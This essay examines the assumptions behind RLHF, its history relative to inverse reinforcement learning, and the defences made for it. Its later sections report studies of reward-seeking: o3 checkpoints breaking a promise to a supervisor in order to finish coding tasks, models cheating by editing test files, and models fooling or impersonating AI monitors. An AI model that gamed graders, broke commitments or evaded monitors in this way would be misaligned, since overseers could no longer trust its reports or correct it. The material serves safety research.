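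Critics of IRL would object to the first assumption. People who label pictures of cats and dogs are usually right, but raters' choices contain the mistakes that Christiano thought a learner must separate from values. Leike and colleagues knew of the objection, since they cited Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but they listed it as a shortcoming of IRL, which they treated as reward modelling from demonstrations. In that passage, they didn't discuss whether comparisons have the same problem.

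"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", the 2018 research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, explicitly covers only one agent and one user. It leaves aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine those of several people. Leike and his colleagues thought reward modeling would work with any answer to those questions, given enough feedback. Four years later, Leike co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which applied the method to pooled judgments.

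In the agenda, Leike and colleagues also give a reason for short episodes and a warning about them. *Myopic* agents, which maximise only their immediate reward, have less incentive to carry out long-term plans. This may make them safer, but the user must then foresee the long-term consequences of each action. A chatbot trained on single responses is similarly myopic from one turn to the next, so its developers get any safety benefit while its raters have to foresee the consequences. Leike and colleagues thought that people could not judge outcomes unaided for tasks with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. They therefore proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user to evaluate harder ones. This is the clearest statement in these papers of when to stop relying on a rater's unaided judgement.

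They expected five main difficulties:

- Users may be unable to provide enough feedback.
- The agent may reach situations unlike those in the feedback.
- It may exploit errors in the reward model.
- Some outcomes are so bad that the agent must avoid them without ever trying them.
- The policy may fail to pursue even a correct reward.

The last of the five is defined as the gap between the reward model and the reward that perfect IRL would recover from the policy's behaviour. None of the five is about people whose preferences change.

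Leike and colleagues said they wanted a "minimal viable product", not a solution to every safety problem, and a method that added little to a developer's costs. By that standard, the bet succeeded. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

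### Shared assumptions and shared sources

Christiano and colleagues named work on learning from people's preferences as their starting point, and mentioned IRL as an option for tasks that people can demonstrate. They took their basic approach from papers by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, and their way of asking for feedback from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012). This history doesn't fit well with saying that RLHF "reinstated" IRL's assumptions, which suggests that someone had removed them and later put them back, or at least that RLHF grew out of IRL.

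By their account, Akrour and colleagues had people compare whole trajectories in small problems and assumed, as Abbeel and Ng had, that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the reward measured the distance from some unknown target policy. They generated the "human" answers for their experiments from their own statistical model, so the experiments could not show whether that model was wrong about how people choose.

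IRL and RLHF could have arrived at the same simplifications separately. A weighted sum of features keeps the mathematics manageable whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons. A reward function that never changes is standard in ordinary reinforcement learning, on which both fields build. RLHF took its choice formula from 1950s statistics and psychology, while Ziebart and colleagues derived theirs from the principle of maximum entropy.

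The 2017 paper does claim one connection to IRL. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could be seen as an instance of cooperative IRL in which the human acts only by stating preferences. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had described a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. (Two of the paper's four authors, Abbeel and Russell, had helped to create IRL.)

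In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. If she simply does what is best for her in the first round, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 more. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each. The totals are

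two paperclips first: 2 × 0.52 + 90 × 0.52 = 47.84

one of each first: (0.52 + 0.48) + 50 × (0.52 + 0.48) = 51

If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect people who know a machine is learning from them to teach it, even at some loss to themselves.

The raters in 2017 seem to have done something similar. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and an agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the game's own score. The choice formula cannot represent teaching because it treats each choice as a noisy report of which clip contains more reward. The learned reward therefore mixes what the raters wanted with what they thought would help the agent. This mixture was useful in Enduro, but it would have misled anyone who read the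 learned reward as a description of the raters' preferences.

Two of the five simplifications are part of the definition of cooperative IRL, which has a single human whose reward parameters never change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups of people with competing aims for future work. So even the tie to IRL that the 2017 team acknowledged would not have led them to model disagreement between people or changes in their preferences.

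Most of the five assumptions are therefore better described as "shared" than "reinstated". But two simplifications were reinstated within RLHF's own history. The 2017 team adjusted the choice formula to account for careless answers, and later teams went back to the unadjusted version. It also kept retraining the reward model while the agent practised, and later teams went back to freezing it.

### A longer history

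Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's premises much further back than robotics, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to consider both how good or bad an outcome would be and how probable it is. They distinguish *assumptions*, which the theory of a field states explicitly, from *presumptions*, which are common practice. Their assumptions include the ideas that people have preferences and that somebody can measure them. They list six presumptions, of which three correspond to parts of RLHF that critics of IRL would recognise:

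- A reward function remains a good target even though people's preferences shift with time and context.
- Choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values.
- One model can successfully represent the preferences of many people.

They argue that each premise made sense in the field it came from. RLHF draws on control theory, where success is clearly defined, and on a theorem from decision theory, which shows that a numerical score can represent one person's choices if they are consistent in certain ways. But RLHF scores text by the pooled judgments of many people, which the theorem doesn't cover. The training software runs just as well when the premises fail, so engineers get no warning that they no longer hold.

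Lambert and colleagues also observe that RLHF papers rarely mention IRL, although both methods try to learn a reward function from people. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method, and call for more comparison between the two.

The papers from 2017 to 2022 support this observation, though discussion of IRL faded gradually. Ibarz and colleagues gave IRL its own paragraph in 2018. In some experiments, they paired clips of an expert's play with clips of the agent's early play and automatically labelled the expert's as better, which they described as closely related to a form of IRL. Two years later, Stiennon and colleagues credited their reward modelling to *learning to rank*, a technique that search engines use to order results from people's ratings or clicks. Ouyang and colleagues traced RLHF to the work on simulated robots and Atari games. A reader would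 have to follow the references at least one step past that work to find the objections to IRL.

A historical argument can suggest where to look for unexamined assumptions, but it can't show that they do harm. The three assumptions also aren't equally hidden. Ouyang and colleagues discussed at length whose preferences they had used, so pooling preferences was hardly an unexamined assumption by 2022. The assumption that preferences stay fixed fits that description better, since nobody on these teams seems to have argued for it. They used a loss that ignores when each comparison was made.

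Some of the relevant lessons came from outside IRL. According to *open problems and fundamental limitations of rlhf*, a post about a 2023 survey, RLHF "faces many old problems" that researchers in safety, ethics and human–computer interaction had been demonstrating for years.

### How a caveat disappears

The choice formula is the clearest recorded case of a caveat getting lost. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as an explicit assumption that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward. In a footnote, they noted that this treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that discounting later moments would also be reasonable. They then added the 10% chance of a random answer and explained why it was needed. They reported that their modifications had helped in early experiments, but none of the six variants they tested in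 the paper removed the allowance for random answers.

Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula in 2018 and listed three modifications to it, but the correction for random answers was not among them. They did explain why they had dropped another feature of the 2017 system, the selection of clips on which several reward models disagreed. It had worked no better than choosing clips at random, and it slowed down training. They also studied how label errors affected their results, so they had not forgotten about human error.

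In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues said they were following the 2017 work in asking people to pick the best option, but they offered four texts instead of two clips. The loss they printed has no correction for human error, and they didn't comment on the change. They too knew that researchers had modelled such error in language tasks, since they cited a 2017 paper by Nguyen and colleagues that applied several error models to an automatic score for translations. They discussed disagreement between raters mainly as a difficulty for quality control, which left human error to be handled by the people who managed the raters instead of by the formula.

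Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the reward model predicts the *log odds* that a summary is the better one, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues cited that work and wrote that the difference between two scores "represents" the log odds that a rater will prefer one response. This wording makes an assumption about people read like a definition of the score. The statement holds only without the correction.

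*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) kept the formula. For a winning response y_w and a losing one y_l, it replaces the gap between the two scores with

Δ = β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))

where π is the probability that the policy gives a response and π_ref is the probability under the model it started from. With σ as the logistic curve, the loss is −log σ(Δ). The paper describes the method as using a simple cross-entropy loss, "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". That phrase concerns the relation between policies and reward functions, and says nothing about whether people choose as the formula predicts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) refers to the formula simply as "the preference model" when it derives the same loss. Anyone who trains a language model with this standard loss adopts the 2017 assumption without the caveats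 that came with it.

The mathematics did not force anyone to give up the correction. In DPO, it would change the loss to

−log(0.9 × σ(Δ) + 0.05)

which takes one line of code. The later teams knew about the correction, and may have left it out because it matters little when most comparisons are close. A sentence to that effect beside the loss would have told later readers when to reconsider it, for instance if their data contained many pairs in which one response was far worse.

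The switch to batches shows that the reason for a design choice can carry over from one paper to the next. Stiennon and colleagues presented batches and closer supervision of the raters as their response to the poor summaries of 2019. Those summaries were obviously copied, so the team had to say what it would do differently. A missing 10% term causes no such visible failure, so nobody had to explain it.

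## The reply that a reward model need not describe human values

A developer could admit that RLHF relies on all five simplifications and still defend it by arguing that a reward model is a temporary training signal. It helps turn a language model into a useful assistant, but isn't used when the assistant answers questions. Abbeel and Ng wanted good driving, not a true account of the driver's wishes, and a chatbot's developers can likewise aim for useful answers without trying to describe human values. The objections of Christiano and of Armstrong and Mindermann would then not apply, since they concern attempts to infer what people value.

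The defence also depends on four other claims: raters can judge work they could not do themselves, the KL penalty keeps errors in the scores from doing much harm, pretraining has already supplied most of the relevant knowledge about people, and later rounds of feedback correct the remaining problems.

### Which problems the defence removes

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list 23 problems with the method. They call 13 of them tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF. The other 10 are fundamental, so overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the line between the two as soft. The five simplifications fall on both sides of it:

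| Simplification | Closest problem in the survey | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | Good feedback on long conversations costs more | Fundamental | Budgets are always limited |
| One noise formula, and fixed preferences | A reward function fits one person's values poorly, because they depend on context and change over time | Fundamental, but a marginal case | Better models of people help, but none can capture context perfectly |
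| Many raters treated as one | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This limits AI alignment in general, not only RLHF |
| Judging the reward by the policy | Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | Tractable | Developers can pay for thorough evaluations |

The training-signal defence works best for the second row. If a reward model isn't meant to describe a person's values, describing them inaccurately is not a failure. The defence is weaker for the third row, because what developers say the scores mean doesn't change how a chatbot trained on pooled scores treats a minority.

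Four of the fundamental problems can arise whatever the reward model is for. People judge difficult work badly, outputs can mislead them, a policy will exploit an imperfect reward, and a policy can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards. These problems are directly relevant to the defence's four claims.

### Judging what one could not do

The first claim is the strongest. Christiano's 2015 argument began from the fact that even a perfect prediction of human behaviour only lets a system match people. Comparisons loosen that limit. A system can try many things, including things no rater could do, and keep what raters judge best, as the simulated backflip clearly shows.

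The limit is then how well the rater can tell good work from bad. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors. They also cite a study by Perry and colleagues in which people overlooked security holes that an AI coding assistant had introduced.

Raters who overlook quality do as much damage as raters who overlook errors. In an example from the survey, an evaluator always rates actions of type A as worth 1. She rates actions of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% she overlooks their merit and rates them 0. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, even though her own ratings of B average 4, compared with 1 for A. If only an expert can appreciate B, raters will train the system away from it.

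So the first claim holds where quality is visible, as in a backflip or a cheerful tone, but it is weakest for tasks where a system most needs to outperform its supervisors.

### How much harm a wrong score can do

The second claim has an exact form. For a prompt x, Zeng and colleagues give the best policy under a KL penalty as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Σ_z π₀(z|x) e^(r(x, z)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and the sum runs over all possible responses z. Casper and colleagues describe this as a form of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward model as the evidence. A large β gives the evidence little weight.

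Suppose a language model gives one of three kinds of answer to a medical question. Most are ordinary, and the reward model correctly scores them at 0. Some include a useful warning and correctly score 2. A few cite invented sources, which the reward model wrongly scores at 4, though they are worth no more than ordinary answers. The best policy then produces each kind in these proportions:

| β | Ordinary | Useful warning | Invented sources |
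|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 2 | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| 1 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

At β = 4, the wrong score and the correct one both have little effect. As β falls, useful warnings at first become more common, but then the invented sources displace them, which is a small example of over-optimisation. The penalty limits the effect of right and wrong scores alike, so a developer has to guess where the gain stops being worth the risk.

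The formula also implies that if no score is wrong by more than δ, the trained policy produces any response at most e^(2δ/β) times as often as it would with correct scores. With δ = 0.1 and β = 1, that factor is 1.2, so small errors have little effect. At β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, it is about 55. The second claim is therefore true of the penalty in principle, but much less true of the weak penalties that developers have often chosen.

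### What pretraining supplies

The starting language model also matters because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text in which people say what they want and which of their own choices they regret. A robot in an IRL experiment had no information about drivers beyond the recordings and the designer's features. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish mistakes from values. Text in which people identify mistakes might supply some of the missing assumptions, although a learner still needs a way to determine whose statements to trust.

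This helps to explain why 5,000 labels were enough for Ziegler and colleagues to teach GPT-2 a cheerful style.

But pretraining also supplies things that developers don't want. Casper and colleagues call a model trained on web text a convenient starting point and "not a principled one". In their example, if the starting model's confident answers are also more often correct, the reward model might learn to reward confidence itself, which training then reinforces. The KL penalty doesn't protect against faults that are already common in the starting model. More generally, even if a model knows what people want, that doesn't determine how training will lead it to use that knowledge.

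### Errors that later rounds miss

Collecting feedback in later rounds is an advantage over relying on a fixed set of demonstrations. Ziegler's summarisers copied text from their sources, which led researchers to write better instructions for labellers and produce better summaries a year later.

However, each round depends on the results of the previous one. Casper and colleagues point out that features the reward model overrates gradually fill the new data, while features it underrates disappear. In the medical example at β = 0.5, both answers in a random pair cite invented sources about two thirds of the time, since 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67. Raters can choose between two such answers, but their choice cannot show that an ordinary answer is better. At β = 0.1, they would almost never see an ordinary answer.

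Timing is a further difficulty. Collecting new labels too often wastes much of the information in the old ones, and waiting too long risks over-optimisation. The survey counts both difficulties as tractable, which seems right. For example, a developer can add answers from older models to the comparisons. But such remedies don't help if raters check the sources no more carefully in the second round than in the first.

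### Models that aim at the reward itself

By using the word "temporary", the defence assumes that a training signal leaves behind only the behaviour it rewarded. A policy might instead learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. A *grader* is whatever process scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this strategy *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

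Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models had learned about their graders. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a fictional state of affairs. In one version, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. They trained one copy of the model on this version and another on the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies then use double quotation marks, the measure is

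gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how an AI system behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

The team first checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but it failed in three of four evaluations for the model trained to please users.

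They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. How much they favored one party over another changed much less when neither was the grader.

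A further experiment set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
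| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 later. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. A developer who tested only the version that expected a reward for honesty would have found a mostly honest model.

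Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the test files when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. In one evaluation, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

These results especially weaken the defence's fourth claim. If a model tracks what its grader rewards, a round of corrective training may teach it only what this grader rewards in this setting. But the results are not direct evidence about RLHF. The team attributes the effect mainly to training on outcomes, and they studied only one production run, using short tasks that were mostly about code. They expect reward-seeking to depend on context, so a chatbot trained on human comparisons might show it in conversation, but they did not test this.

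In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who writes as vigji tried and failed to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Either Olmo's training had not produced reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues raise the second possibility for any null result with a new model.

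### When reward-seeking should appear

*Physics of RL* gives a theoretical reason to expect both outcomes. A model can earn high rewards without representing reward at all, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training situation. In the essay's toy model, such local skills compete with reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about the grader. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more effective or if the model gets better at it faster. With many environments, reward-seeking has a further advantage if what the model learns about pleasing one grader carries over to the next, since local skills often don't carry over. More varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. The essay calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic, so this is a hypothesis to test.

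Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates one such pressure with small language models. The experimenters gave some responses a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. As in natural selection, if 20% of all responses but 30% of the rewarded ones have the trait, and the next generation copies only the rewarded ones, the share rises to 30%. This process cannot spread a trait that no response has, even a useful one.

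A developer can therefore use a training signal for a narrow purpose and still get broad effects. This is true whether or not the reward model describes anyone's values, so the defence doesn't address the problem.

### Principles, AI raters, rubrics and automatic checks

By 2026 developers had another reply, which was to use fewer human comparisons. Four changes matter most.

Developers can write down principles instead of inferring a standard from thousands of choices. Casper and colleagues describe an early version from a second 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who prompted an AI assistant to identify responses that broke written specifications.

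With AI raters, a language model makes the comparisons, which costs far less than paying people. Casper and colleagues cite experiments by three teams in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. They also note that people still write the prompts and that the rater learned from human text. Somebody has to establish that an AI rater is aligned before a developer can rely on it to align another model.

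A language model that checks the email about the late assignment against a rubric might give two points for a new date, one for an apology and one for brevity. This scoring doesn't use a choice formula, but somebody had to decide that the new date matters twice as much as the apology.

**Automatic checks.** For mathematics and code, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, describes the usual scheme. The model makes 16 to 64 attempts at a problem, and each earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then uses

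advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The five simplifications fare differently under each change:

| Simplification | Written principles | AI raters | Rubrics | Automatic checks |
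|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | Kept | Eased, since a model can read long records cheaply | Kept, unless an item covers later results | Removed if the check covers the final result |
| One noise formula | Moved to the reading of the text | Kept if the choices train a reward model | Replaced by chosen weights | Removed |
| Many raters treated as one | Moved to the authors | Moved to the AI rater's own training | Moved to the authors | Moved to whoever picks the tasks and tests |
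| Fixed preferences | Kept until someone edits the text | Kept until someone replaces the rater | Kept until someone edits the rubric | Harmless for arithmetic, kept where goals change |
| Judging the reward by the policy | Eased, since people can read the text | Kept | Eased, since people can read the rubric | Eased, since people can inspect the test |

The improvement in the last row is underrated. Anyone reading a rubric can see that it omits accuracy, while a preference for copied sentences can't be read from a reward model's billions of parameters. People still have to notice the omission and trust the model that applies the rubric.

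Automatic checks need the fewest assumptions about people, but they also leave out the most of what people value. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contrasts human judgement, which rewards an action in some situations and not in others, with a scorer that checks only whether the task is complete. Such a scorer would have rewarded o3 for every broken promise that led to working code.

Developers can add a language model that watches for cheating and lowers the reward when it finds any. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that this can teach the model being trained to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They cite cases in which models trained against AI judges learned to impersonate the judge or to cheat too subtly for it to notice. AI judges can therefore be misled, as human raters can.

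When a monitor detects cheating, their alternative confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, rather than penalising it. The developer deletes these parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, deleting the parameters also prevented kinds of cheating that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task.
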